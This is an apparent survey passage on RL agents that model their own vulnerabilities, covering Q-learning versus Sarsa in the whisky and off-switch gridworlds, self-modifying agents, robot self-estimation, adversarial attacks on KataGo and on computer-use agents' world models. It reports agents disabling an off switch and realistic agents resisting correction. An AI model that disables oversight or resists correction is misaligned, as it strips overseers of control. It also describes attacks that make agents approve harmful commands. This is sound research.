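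Q-learning and Sarsa are learning rules that differ in how they value the next state. When Q-learning updates its estimate for an action, it adds the reward to the value of the best action in the next state. Sarsa adds the reward to the value of the action that the agent takes next. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) illustrates the difference with agents that walk near a cliff and explore at a rate of 0.3. Q-learning's estimates leave out the chance that a random step will take the agent over the edge, whereas Sarsa's include it, so the Sarsa agent learns to keep a safe distance.

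In the whisky world, Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, a neural-network agent based on Q-learning, and it drank the whisky. With Sarsa's update rule instead, the same agent learned to avoid it. Rainbow can add up the real rewards from several steps before it uses an estimate. With three steps, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because those totals reflected some of the loss from stumbling about. Leike and colleagues therefore used one step in the main comparison. They left out their other agent, A2C, because it has no exploration rate of this kind for the whisky to raise.

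Rainbow's input already included the equivalent of the "changed" flag, but nothing in its training targets made that information useful. Q-learning computes values as if a drunk agent could still walk straight to the gold, so the walk is worth as much to a drunk agent as to a sober one. An agent can therefore have a fact about itself in its input and still plan as if it made no difference.

Leike and colleagues explained the result by the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, repeated the experiment on a smaller grid and found that this explanation does not hold. They tested two forms of Sarsa, both on-policy. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that the agent executes, including a random one taken while drunk. Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's policy, as if there were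 no interference. They also tested an evolution strategy, which tries whole policies and moves towards those that get the most reward.

| Algorithm | Tested by | Future value comes from | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, one step | Leike and colleagues | Best next action | Yes |
| Rainbow, three steps | Leike and colleagues | Three real rewards, then the best action | No |
| Rainbow with Sarsa's rule | Leike and colleagues | Action taken next | No |
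| Q-learning | Langlois and Everitt | Best next action | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Langlois and Everitt | Action drawn from the policy | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Langlois and Everitt | Action executed next | No |
| Evolution strategy | Langlois and Everitt | Total reward of whole episodes | No |

The result depends on whether the value estimates include the interference. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learn the values of a world in which nothing interferes with the agent's actions, if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The evolution strategy avoids the whisky because policies that lead the agent to drink it earn less reward, and the algorithm doesn't need to represent the cause.

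Designers do not always want an agent to take the interference into account. In another test world, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. None of the four algorithms distinguishes damage from supervision. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy, which avoided the whisky, also pressed the button, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, which drank the whisky, did not.

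Langlois and Everitt note that designers can get the right behaviour in both worlds by choosing which actions the agent learns from. In the whisky world, a Q-learning agent that learns from its intended actions will see that they often fail after the whisky, and will learn to avoid the whisky. In the off-switch world, Leike and colleagues instead had to change Rainbow's code so that it learned from the executed action, which made it ignore the interruptions. These agents learn values directly, without a world model, but the shortcut example shows that the choice of which actions to log affects a model in the same way.

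### Ignorant, realistic and hedonistic agents

Everitt and colleagues study the same problem in theory, for an agent that can rewrite itself at will. At each step the agent chooses an action in the world together with the policy that it will follow from the next step on. It may also be able to change its utility function, which scores each step between 0 and 1. They define three ways of evaluating such a choice:

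$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi}\right], \qquad Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\right], \qquad Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\right]$$

Here u_t is the agent's current utility function, u_{t+1} is its utility function after the change, π is the policy it is evaluating, and π_{t+1} is the policy the change will install.

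The ignorant agent evaluates the future as if its policy would stay the same. Everitt and colleagues prove that it is indifferent to self-modification, since it assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in the modification. It may therefore damage itself by accident. In the shortcut task, where the damage comes with an apparent gain, it values the shortcut at 10 and chooses it every time. The ignorant agent is the theoretical counterpart of a planner whose model leaves out changes to the agent.

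The realistic agent predicts what its changed self will do and judges the results by its present utility function. It values the shortcut at 3.03. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs will also be optimal by the original utility function, at least in the situations the agent reaches.

The hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that discovers a command that makes its utility function always return 1. The hedonistic agent uses the command because this guarantees the highest possible score. The realistic agent does not, because an agent that rates every move equally would win fewer games.

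A better world model would not necessarily turn an ignorant agent into a realistic one. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could model self-modification and still evaluate the future in the ignorant way. Rainbow comes close to this in the whisky world, where its input includes the change but its learning rule ignores it. The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, whereas a real agent would have to learn this. A drawback of realistic agents is that they resist their designers' attempts to correct a mistaken utility function. They may also switch off their own exploration because exploring lowers the reward they expect.

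### Small errors that grow

Real agents do not always choose the best modification. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) reports an experiment on coding agents given different statements of values, which were either fixed or open to revision by the agents as they worked. With fixed values, the agents assigned "openness" had the highest average score on a programming benchmark, and those assigned "conservation" had the lowest. When the agents could revise their values, the openness group did significantly worse than before and the conservation group significantly better, over ten runs for each variant. The scores do not show whether the agents foresaw the effects of their revisions.

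Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, work out how bad such mistakes can become. They consider an agent whose choice at the start is worth at most ε less than the best one, counting all discounted future utility. If the agent can modify itself, its expected loss from step t onwards can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

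This happens because the agent discounts future utility. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^{t−1}δ when the agent makes its first choice, so allowing a small error now can permit a large loss later. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.5, the agent can lose up to 0.01 at step 1, 0.16 at step 5 and 1.28 at step 8. From step 9 on it can lose 2, which is all the utility it could have gained. An agent that makes errors of the same size but cannot modify itself keeps its original policy, so its choice at step 9 is still within 0.01 of the best option.

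Mistaken knowledge does not have this effect in Tětek and colleagues' analysis, so a slightly inaccurate model is less dangerous for a self-modifying agent than a slightly inaccurate search. Suppose an agent optimises perfectly, but its utility function is off by 0.01 at each step. With the same discount factor, it loses at most 0.04, however long it runs and whether or not it can modify itself. The limit is about the same if its predicted probabilities are off by at most one percentage point.

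This reassurance does not apply to the model that leaves out the damage in the shortcut task. The theorem requires the agent's predictions to be nearly right in every situation and to account for self-modification. When an agent intends a correct turn after the shortcut, the model trained on executed turns predicts success with probability 1, but the true probability is 0.55.

All these limits describe the worst case. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would deteriorate this fast, and they assume that it can make any change to itself at any time. They also leave open whether an agent that knew it was fallible would be more reluctant to modify itself, though its reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors.

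### Robots that estimate their own bodies

Research on robot bodies has gone much further in practice. No simulation matches a real robot exactly, and real robots wear out, so engineers often train a policy on many simulated bodies with different masses, motors and joints. The policy has to work with all of them, and it performs better if it can identify which one it is controlling.

It can find out by comparing its commands with the results. As *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) explains, the gap between the commanded and actual positions of the joints contains information about the body and the ground. A log of intended actions provides the same information in the shortcut task. The agent could not tell a weak motor from a gentle command using only a record of the leg's movements.

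This work extends the method of *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), which trained a four-legged robot in two stages. In the first, the simulator supplied 17 numbers that described the body and the ground, including motor strength, payload and friction. An encoder compressed these to eight numbers for the walking policy. Reinforcement learning trained the encoder and the policy together, so the eight numbers only had to contain what affected how the robot should walk. In the second stage, another network learned to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of the robot's states and actions. Using these estimates, the real robot adapted in less than a second, without further training.

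The eight numbers don't have to separate the robot from its surroundings. Kumar and colleagues note that different parameters can have identical effects on what the robot observes. If a leg rises less than the robot commanded, the cause may be a weak motor or a heavy load. If the same gait suits both, the robot can compensate for a weak motor without representing the weakness as its own. The jammed arm and the jammed panel in the workshop are a similar case.

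The choice of training data also mattered. A robot given its true parameters walks smoothly, so data from its walks would contain few examples of anything going wrong. Kumar and colleagues instead collected data while the robot walked using the second network's poor estimates. The network could then learn to recover from situations that its own errors had caused.

Kumar and colleagues chose which parameters to supply, whereas OpenAI's robot hand for solving a Rubik's cube had to learn what was worth estimating. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes training the hand's policy, a network with a memory, in a wide range of randomised simulations without giving it their parameters. In later simulated tests, the experimenters disabled a random joint after the hand had flipped the cube ten times. Failures rose sharply and then gradually fell as the hand adapted, but it never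 did quite as well as hands with a joint broken from the start. One explanation the paper suggests is that the memory had already settled on some information and become harder to change.

When the experimenters erased the memory in the middle of a run, the hand took longer over the next flips and then sped up again, so the memory must have held something useful. Probes could also predict from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Their accuracy started near chance and rose to over 80% as the hand handled the cube. For the cube's mass, it reached only 50–60%, perhaps because mass matters less for this task. All four parameters the experimenters probed described the cube or the simulated physics, so the only evidence that the hand represented its own broken joint is its behaviour.

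Evidence that a robot uses an estimate of its own body is clearer in Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*. Their walking policy takes an explicit description of the robot's body as input, and a separate network estimates the limits of each joint and the weight of the trunk from 0.4 seconds of movement. They restricted the front right leg of a real robot, or loaded its back with battery packs, and ran ten trials in each condition. The walking policy was the same throughout, but it received either the current estimate or a fixed description of a standard robot:

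| Change to the robot | Success with the standard description | Success with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leg joints limited to 10% of their range | 0% | 30% |
| Leg joints limited to 30% of their range | 20% | 80% |
| 2.5 kg load | 30% | 70% |
| 5 kg load | 0% | 50% |

Changing only what the policy received about its own body therefore changed how well the robot walked. When it received the estimate for a restricted leg, the robot kept that leg on the ground like a crutch and swung the opposite one forward. In simulation, Li and colleagues also replaced the physical quantities with a learned summary of them. Both versions performed nearly as well as a policy that received the true parameters, and generally better than one that chose actions directly from the recent history. Li and colleagues note that such direct policies typically need several seconds of history to adapt.

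These robots learned policies rather than world models for planning, and in two of the three projects the designers chose which parameters the robot should estimate. But the training could be adapted to a world model and to a controller. Suppose the agent in the shortcut task has a controller that replaces a fraction e of its turns with random ones, and e differs from one training episode to the next. Taking an undamaging path to the junctions, with no penalty this time, is worth 10 × (1 − e/2)², which is more than the safe route's 8 only if e is below about 0.21. The agent could estimate e before choosing a route by making a few trial moves and comparing them with a log of its intended actions. If e were the same in every episode, the model could include its effect in the predicted outcomes without representing e itself.

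## Whether a model can contain the agent's own vulnerabilities

A robot can detect a weak leg by comparing its commands with its movements. Other weaknesses are harder to detect because the mistakes look like good decisions to the agent. An error in the world model may make a bad action look like the best one, so the planner chooses it. The agent may also judge positions to be safe when an opponent can win from them. Someone may create new weaknesses by damaging the agent or tampering with the data it learns from.

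### Knowing where an error is

At first sight, a model cannot contain its own errors. Suppose the workshop model values a worn machine at 7 and also records that this value is 3 too high. The agent can subtract 3, which leaves no error to represent.

This argument works only if the model includes the direction of the error as well as its size. Suppose the agent knows that its estimates for a certain make of machine are off by 3, but are too high as often as they are too low. Subtracting 3 would remove the error half of the time and double it the other half, so the best estimate remains 7. The information is still useful, because the agent can inspect such a machine before relying on it.

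For yes-or-no predictions, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, work out how far the two kinds of knowledge can come apart. A model that gives a repair a probability p of succeeding also implies how wrong it expects to be. Its expected squared error is p(1 − p), or 0.16 when p is 0.8. If such repairs really succeed with probability p*, the expected squared error is

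$$p(1-p) + (p^* - p)(1 - 2p)$$

With p* = 0.6, this comes to 0.28. If a second predictor, trained only to forecast the model's error, learns to expect 0.28 in these cases, we can solve the formula for p* and get 0.6. A better forecast of the error therefore reveals the right answer here.

Gollakota and colleagues prove a general version. An error forecast that beats the model's own estimate always points to a group of cases in which the model's probabilities are systematically off, and any such group makes a better error forecast possible. With squared error, the exception is a prediction of 0.5, which has an error of 0.25 whatever happens. Some networks output both a prediction and its expected error. If that expected error is much more accurate than the estimate implied by the prediction, the prediction can still be improved.

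A prediction of 0.5 may describe a fair coin or a machine the agent has never seen. The expected error is the same, but more data would reduce it only for the machine. Researchers call the uncertainty about the coin aleatoric and the uncertainty about the machine epistemic. A planner needs an estimate of epistemic uncertainty in particular, because its model may be wrong where that uncertainty is high.

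The theorem covers yes-or-no outcomes, where every prediction comes with an implied error. A value estimate of 7 doesn't indicate how far off it may be, so a forecast of its error can add information even when nobody can improve the estimate. The forecast is also useful to a system that can decline to act. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the theorem to models that can abstain and finds that how close they come to ideal performance depends on how well they forecast their own mistakes.

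### How planning finds the model's errors

Suppose an agent can take a familiar action, which its model correctly values at 6, or one of nine unfamiliar actions, each really worth 5. The model's estimate for each unfamiliar action is either 2 too high or 2 too low, independently and with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the planner picks the action with the highest estimate. The probability that at least one of the nine estimates is 7 is 1 − (1/2)⁹, or 99.8%, so the planner almost always chooses an unfamiliar action that the model values at 7 but is worth only 5.

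With only one unfamiliar action, the agent would make this mistake half of the time. Considering more options makes it do worse here, because each one is another chance for an overestimate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary prediction, where an error often has no further effect. A planner searches for high predicted returns, which leads it to the errors that inflate them.

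An agent that acts in the world can correct its model when an action turns out worse than predicted, but one that learns from a fixed set of records gets no such correction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that an action missing from the records may keep its random initial value, and that the planner may select it if that value is high.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this failure an exact definition. Write J(π) for the real expected return of a policy π, and J̃(π) for its return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies such that

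$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad \text{but} \quad \tilde{J}(\pi') > \tilde{J}(\pi)$$

The workshop model in which servicing a worn machine does nothing is exploitable in this sense, because it ranks always running the machine above the policy that is really best.

The paper's main theorem concerns models with the right rewards but possibly wrong transitions, in environments with finitely many states and actions. Suppose the set of policies under consideration includes some randomising policy together with all small variations of it. The model must then either rank every pair of policies as the real environment does, treat all the policies as equally good, or reverse the order of some pair. The theorem excludes tasks in which all the policies really are equally good. The result still holds if the agent is restricted to nearly optimal policies, or to nearly deterministic ones. A model that is proper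 value equivalent for all the policies in the set ranks them correctly, since it gives each policy its true value. But MuZero's training loss is tied to the values of a single policy, so it provides little assurance that MuZero's model meets this condition.

A reversed pair may be harmless if the two policies are almost equally good. The paper therefore also asks when a model can reverse a pair by more than some margin ε, both in reality and in its own estimates. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states for any action. Reversals larger than ε are impossible if

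$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. For ε = 1, the right side simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model that misplaces at most 1% of the probability is safe up to a horizon of 11 steps, or a discount factor of about 0.91. For a horizon of 101 steps, the model may misplace at most 0.01%, so planning about ten times as far ahead requires a model a hundred times as accurate.

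### Forecasts of the model's error

In the example with nine unfamiliar actions, the agent can avoid the mistake without learning what any of them is worth. It only has to know that its estimates for them may be off by 2, and subtract 2 from each. The highest possible estimate is then 5, so the agent takes the familiar action and gets 6. This is the pessimism principle, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes as subtracting a penalty that is large where the data are thin. A drawback is that if one of the nine actions were really worth 7, the agent would still miss it whenever the model underestimated it, which would be half of the time.

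The usual way to set the size of the penalty is to train an ensemble, a set of models that start from different random weights, and measure how much they disagree. Suppose three models value an unfamiliar action at 9, 7 and 5, and all value a familiar one at 6. The averages are 7 and 6, so an agent that only averages picks the unfamiliar action. The standard deviation of the unfamiliar action's three estimates is 1.63, so an agent that subtracts this as a penalty values the action at 5.37 and picks the familiar one.

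Disagreement between ensemble members can also help separate ignorance from chance. In the ensembles that *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes, each member predicts probabilities. After enough data, all members should agree that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, so any disagreement reflects a lack of data. However, according to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), the total variance of an ensemble's predictions combines ignorance and chance, and researchers have interpreted penalties based on it as penalties for either one.

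Until recently, such ensembles consisted of models that predict the next state. Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientTDMPC*, trained what they believe is the first ensemble of value-equivalent dynamics models. Several dynamics functions imagine what follows from the same actions, and shared reward and value functions learn to make correct predictions from all of them. The agent then chooses among plans by their average estimated return. The ensemble also provides a penalty:

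$$J = \hat{Q} - \beta\,\hat{\sigma}$$

where Q̂ is the average estimate, σ̂ measures the disagreement about it and β sets the degree of pessimism. Because the disagreement is about return, it ignores errors that make no difference to value.

The agent applies the penalty when it replans from old situations to produce new training targets for its policy. It never carries out these plans, so it cannot discover their errors through experience. On two sets of simulated control tasks, the method matched its predecessor's final performance with 57% fewer steps in the environment. That figure reflects several changes, including averaging over plans of different lengths. Evers and colleagues also found that the best amount of pessimism varies by task.

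An agent with only one model has some of this information. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, compare the value function's direct estimate for a state with estimates made by first running the model forward one step, two steps and so on. If the model and value function are both right, all these estimates agree. Suppose the workshop agent sees a good machine in an unfamiliar colour, and its value function gives 8. If its model predicts a reward of 9 followed by a worn machine worth 4, the one-step estimate is 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 11. At least one of the two estimates is wrong, but the agent cannot tell which.

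Filos and colleagues tested this on five Procgen video games, using an agent with a MuZero-style model. The estimates disagreed little on levels the agent had trained on and more on new levels, though training on more levels reduced the disagreement on new ones. In a small grid world, a policy that avoided disagreement performed better when the experimenters made movement more random. The signal can still miss errors, because a model and a value function that are wrong in matching ways will agree. Training both on real experience makes this less likely.

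MuZero's standard search does not use such information. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* that it carries values back through the tree without the model's uncertainty. Their version carries both, and uses the uncertainty to seek out situations the agent can learn from. It solved versions of Deep Sea, a test in which reward is very hard to find, that the standard search practically never solves. MuZero's policy prior does offer partial protection, because it keeps the search near familiar actions. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a robot planner that samples its plans around an existing policy's actions, which reduces exploitation of the model but does not eliminate it.

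### A model of the world model's mistakes

The most explicit forecast of this kind comes from a separate network that predicts the world model's errors, which Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) call a self-model in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*. Their agent moves around a simulated room, where it can push and turn nearby objects. In the main version, the world model infers an action from what happened before and after it. The self-model receives the two latest images and a possible next action, and predicts the world model's loss at each of the next several steps.

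The agent gets no reward and prefers actions with a high predicted loss, so it seeks out its own errors. It first learned to predict the effects of its own movement, then turned to objects because they were harder to predict. It eventually had an object within reach in about 60% of frames, compared with 0.4% for an agent that moved at random. This experience improved its world model, which identified the force applied to an object in 51% of difficult test cases, compared with 42% for the randomly moving agent's model.

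The self-model passes the test for use in a practical sense, because its output determines what the agent does. That output also reflects some of the agent's behaviour. The loss several steps ahead depends on what the agent does in the meantime, so the self-model has to average over the agent's likely actions.

A forecast of the world model's loss does not show whether more experience would reduce that loss. If the agent presses an object straight into the floor, nothing moves however hard it presses, so the world model can never infer the force. An agent that seeks high predicted loss is then drawn to something it cannot learn. An agent trained to maximize reward could instead use the forecast to avoid situations its model handles badly, though Haber and colleagues did not test this.

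Staying away from them is not always safe either. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot that had to cross an arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, using a distance sensor that showed only part of the scene. A penalty on the disagreement of the world model's predictions raised the collision rate:

| Weight of the penalty | Penalty on model disagreement | Penalty on predicted collisions |
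|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% |

The model was most uncertain where the scene was ambiguous, which had little to do with where the obstacles were. The first penalty therefore steered the robot towards predictable places, some of them close to obstacles. The second penalty came from a small network trained on the robot's past collisions, and worked without changes to the world model or the planner. Wang limits the conclusion to partly observed settings with abrupt costs, and expects disagreement to work better elsewhere. The result suggests that a value-equivalent agent should forecast errors in value rather than errors about the next state.

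### Superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

Go programs are a cleaner test of whether an accurate model includes the agent's weaknesses, because many are given the exact rules. One is KataGo, an open-source program that trains by playing against itself and, like MuZero, chooses moves by tree search. Its model of how the board changes has no errors to exploit.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat the Go program KataGo. Their first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. A simple rule against early passing stopped this completely. They then trained another adversary against the version with this rule. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole group.

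| KataGo's simulations per move | Second adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

These figures are for KataGo without the rule against passing. With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary loses to amateurs but beats KataGo by exploiting one specific weakness. For most of a lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

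The adversary's search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. KataGo's search uses the same network to predict its own moves. So both sides had a good model of KataGo's behaviour, but only the adversary had learned that some of this behaviour loses. An agent can therefore predict its own moves accurately without identifying which of them are mistakes.

When Wang and colleagues opened the ring by changing a single stone, a few of the network's internal channels changed sharply. Training against the attack altered the same channels. The network's internal state therefore contained information about the ring, but the network still evaluated the danger incorrectly.

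### Attempts to remove the weakness

KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from positions that arise in the attack. The original adversary then won almost no games. After further training against the new network, the adversary won 47% of games when the network used 4,096 simulations per move, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after more training, along with two others. In one, an adversary and a defender took turns to improve over nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. New adversaries beat all three:

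| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Defender's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions | 91% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The win rates are not directly comparable because the amount of search differs. The adversary in the second row won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 simulations. The last adversary from the nine rounds, however, still won 42% when the defender used 65,536. The 91% win rate in the first row came from a new trick in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. Most of the other successful attacks were variations on the ring.

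Each defender learned to beat the adversaries it had faced, and defending against a fixed attack took little compute. But what the defenders learned did not transfer reliably to other versions of the attack that human players find about as easy to handle. A player who understood the weakness would know that they misjudge rings in general, and would take care with any ring. Nothing in these results suggests that KataGo's network learned such a general fact about itself.

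### Why self-play does not reveal it

KataGo learns to predict who will win from games it plays against itself. Suppose a position contains a trap that lets any opponent who knows about it beat KataGo every time. In self-play, the opponent is another copy of KataGo, and suppose it finds the winning move in only one game in a thousand. The correct value of the position for KataGo is then a 99.9% chance of winning in self-play, but zero against an opponent who knows the trap. More self-play games would only make the estimate of 99.9% more precise.

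Value equivalence is defined over a set of policies, which here includes the opponent's as well as the agent's. A model can therefore treat safe positions as equivalent to ones that a different opponent would win, unless the training opponents include one that wins from those positions. This follows from the definitions, not from any experiment on Go, but it is consistent with the finding that each defender learned to handle the attacks it had faced.

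In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but Wang and colleagues note that KataGo's training evidently had not reached that point. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing only against an equal that reasons the same way discourages exploration. They had ruled out the convolutional network as the cause of the vulnerability, which left self-play as a likely cause, though they did not test this directly. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents. MuZero also learns its Go values through self-play, so a perfect model of the rules would not give it knowledge of its own vulnerabilities either.

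### Tampering and attacks on the world model

An attacker can also target the world model itself. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that operate a computer and use a world model to predict what a command will do before they run it. For some categories of input, attackers could make the prediction wrong in up to 95% of cases. An agent that trusts the prediction may then approve a harmful command. The world model can also create a new way for private information to leak.

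Imgrund and colleagues consider some of these errors fixable and others inherent in approximate prediction. No program can predict the running time of every other program, because that would solve the halting problem, which is provably impossible. A model also cannot predict truly random outcomes or account for system changes it has no information about. It could still learn to recognise such commands and flag them as unpredictable, and the agent could then test them in an isolated copy of the system. The model would then identify where it errs without supplying the right answer. These warnings would be less reliable against an attacker, who can look for cases in which the model is confident and wrong, as KataGo was.

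Research on robots has found weaknesses at an earlier stage. Imgrund and colleagues cite work in which people who could interfere with a simulator planted hidden behaviour in the policy trained on it. An ensemble would offer little protection against such tampering. If someone altered the workshop's records so that servicing never seemed to repair a machine, every model trained on them would make the same false prediction, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the prediction was reliable.

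Damage to a robot's body shows up in its movements, but tampering may leave no trace in the observations. If it leaves none, the encoder cannot distinguish episodes with tampering from episodes without it, and the model can only average over both.

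## Environments that respond to the agent's policy

Value equivalence assumes that an action in a given state has the same consequences whatever the agent tends to do at other times. This can fail when others know how the agent behaves. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) give the example of a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, without other drivers being able to tell which. Journeys take longer on careful days, but presumably the reduction in accidents justifies this. If a whole fleet always drives carefully, however, other drivers learn this and cut in front of the cars more often, which makes journeys even longer and removes some of the extra safety. A model trained on the random days would therefore underestimate the careful fleet's journey times and accident rate.

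In a policy-responsive environment, rewards or transitions depend on the agent's policy as well as on the action taken. For example, researchers trained adversaries against KataGo that adapted to how it plays. Markets can also respond to a policy. If a large fund always sells on the last day of the month, other traders may sell the day before. Bell and colleagues formalise the idea by adding the policy to the inputs of a Markov decision process, so that the reward becomes r(s, a, π). *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, describes environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations.

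Some of these cases reduce to ordinary ones. For example, if drivers respond only to what the cars did last month, a designer can add last month's record to the state. The difficult cases are those where the environment responds to the policy itself.

### Two one-step games

Grimm and colleagues developed value equivalence for ordinary Markov decision processes. The two examples below apply their definitions to games that respond to the agent's policy, and the results are direct calculations rather than published theorems.

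In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds 1,000 and an opaque box holds either 1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it guessed that the agent would take one box. Suppose the agent takes one box with probability p, and the predictor makes its guess by drawing an action from the same policy. The guess and the agent's action are separate draws, so the million is there with probability p whichever action the agent takes. The policy's value is

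$$v(p) = p \cdot 1{,}000{,}000\,p + (1-p)(1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000\,(1-p)$$

The best policy is always to take one box. The last expression also gives the value of a policy in a simpler game with no predictor, which pays 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for two. A fixed model of that simpler game is therefore proper value equivalent for every policy, although it gives the wrong payoff for each action under any policy that randomises.

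An agent that learns from rewards would arrive at a different model. If it tosses a fair coin, it earns 500,000 on average when it takes one box and 501,000 when it takes two. A model fitted to these averages is right about the coin-tossing policy and wrong about the alternatives:

| Policy | True value | Fixed model (1,000,000 and 1,000) | Model fitted to coin-tossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
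| Coin toss | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Always two boxes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 501,000 |

A planner that uses the fitted model takes two boxes and, once the predictor responds, earns 1,000. The same happens with data from any single policy that sometimes takes one box and sometimes takes two, because under that policy taking two boxes always earns 1,000 more than taking one.

Data from several policies can reverse the preference. Suppose the agent took one box 48% of the time in half of the rounds and 52% of the time in the other half, and the predictor always used the current policy. Slightly more of the one-box choices then come from the rounds in which the million was more common. The averages are 500,800 for one box and 500,200 for two, so the planner takes one box. In general, one box leads by

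$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)} - 1{,}000$$

where p̄ is the average of p over the rounds and Var(p) is its variance. In Rezende and colleagues' forest task, a hug was misleading evidence about which bear the agent had met. Here the action is evidence about which policy the agent was following, and the resulting bias happens to help.

In another game, the agent chooses heads or tails and earns 1 if its choice differs from the predictor's guess. If it chooses heads with probability q, and the predictor again draws its guess from the agent's policy, the value is

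$$v(q) = q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

Always choosing heads or always choosing tails earns 0. Tossing a fair coin earns 0.5, the most any policy can earn. A fixed model that values both deterministic policies correctly must assign a reward of 0 to both heads and tails, so it gives every policy a value of 0, including the best one.

No choice of rewards makes a fixed one-step model value equivalent for three or more policies. In such a model, the value of a policy is a weighted average of the two rewards, so it is a straight line in q. The true value is a parabola, and a straight line meets a parabola at most twice, so the model can match the true value for at most two policies. An ordinary environment is always a value-equivalent model of itself, but this one isn't a fixed model because it responds to the agent's policy.

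### Why deterministic policies are no longer enough

Grimm and colleagues prove that a model needs to be right only about deterministic policies, but their proof relies on some deterministic policy being optimal. An ordinary one-step problem always has such a policy, because randomising only averages the rewards of the separate actions, and an average cannot exceed the largest of them. In the heads-or-tails game, however, randomising also changes the rewards, because it makes the agent harder to predict.

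Bell and colleagues make the same point with a story called Death in Damascus. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted the agent's policy and gone to the city where he expects to find the agent. Survival is worth 10, so this is the heads-or-tails game with larger payoffs, and the only optimal policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2.

In Newcomb's problem the best policy is deterministic, so a fixed model that is right about both deterministic policies still leads to the right choice. But Bell and colleagues point out that the best policy does not satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, the rule that a state's value under the best policy equals the value of its best action. For an agent that always takes one box, taking one box is worth 1,000,000, while taking both boxes just once would be worth 1,001,000. A planner that improves one action at a time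 would therefore abandon the best policy.

It also matters whether the predictor guesses the agent's action or its policy. If it guesses the action and is right 99% of the time whatever the agent does, taking one box earns 990,000 on average and taking both earns 11,000. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent this case. They consider a predictor of the policy more realistic for AI systems, which can randomise their actions but may have source code that others can read.

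### What value-based learners settle on

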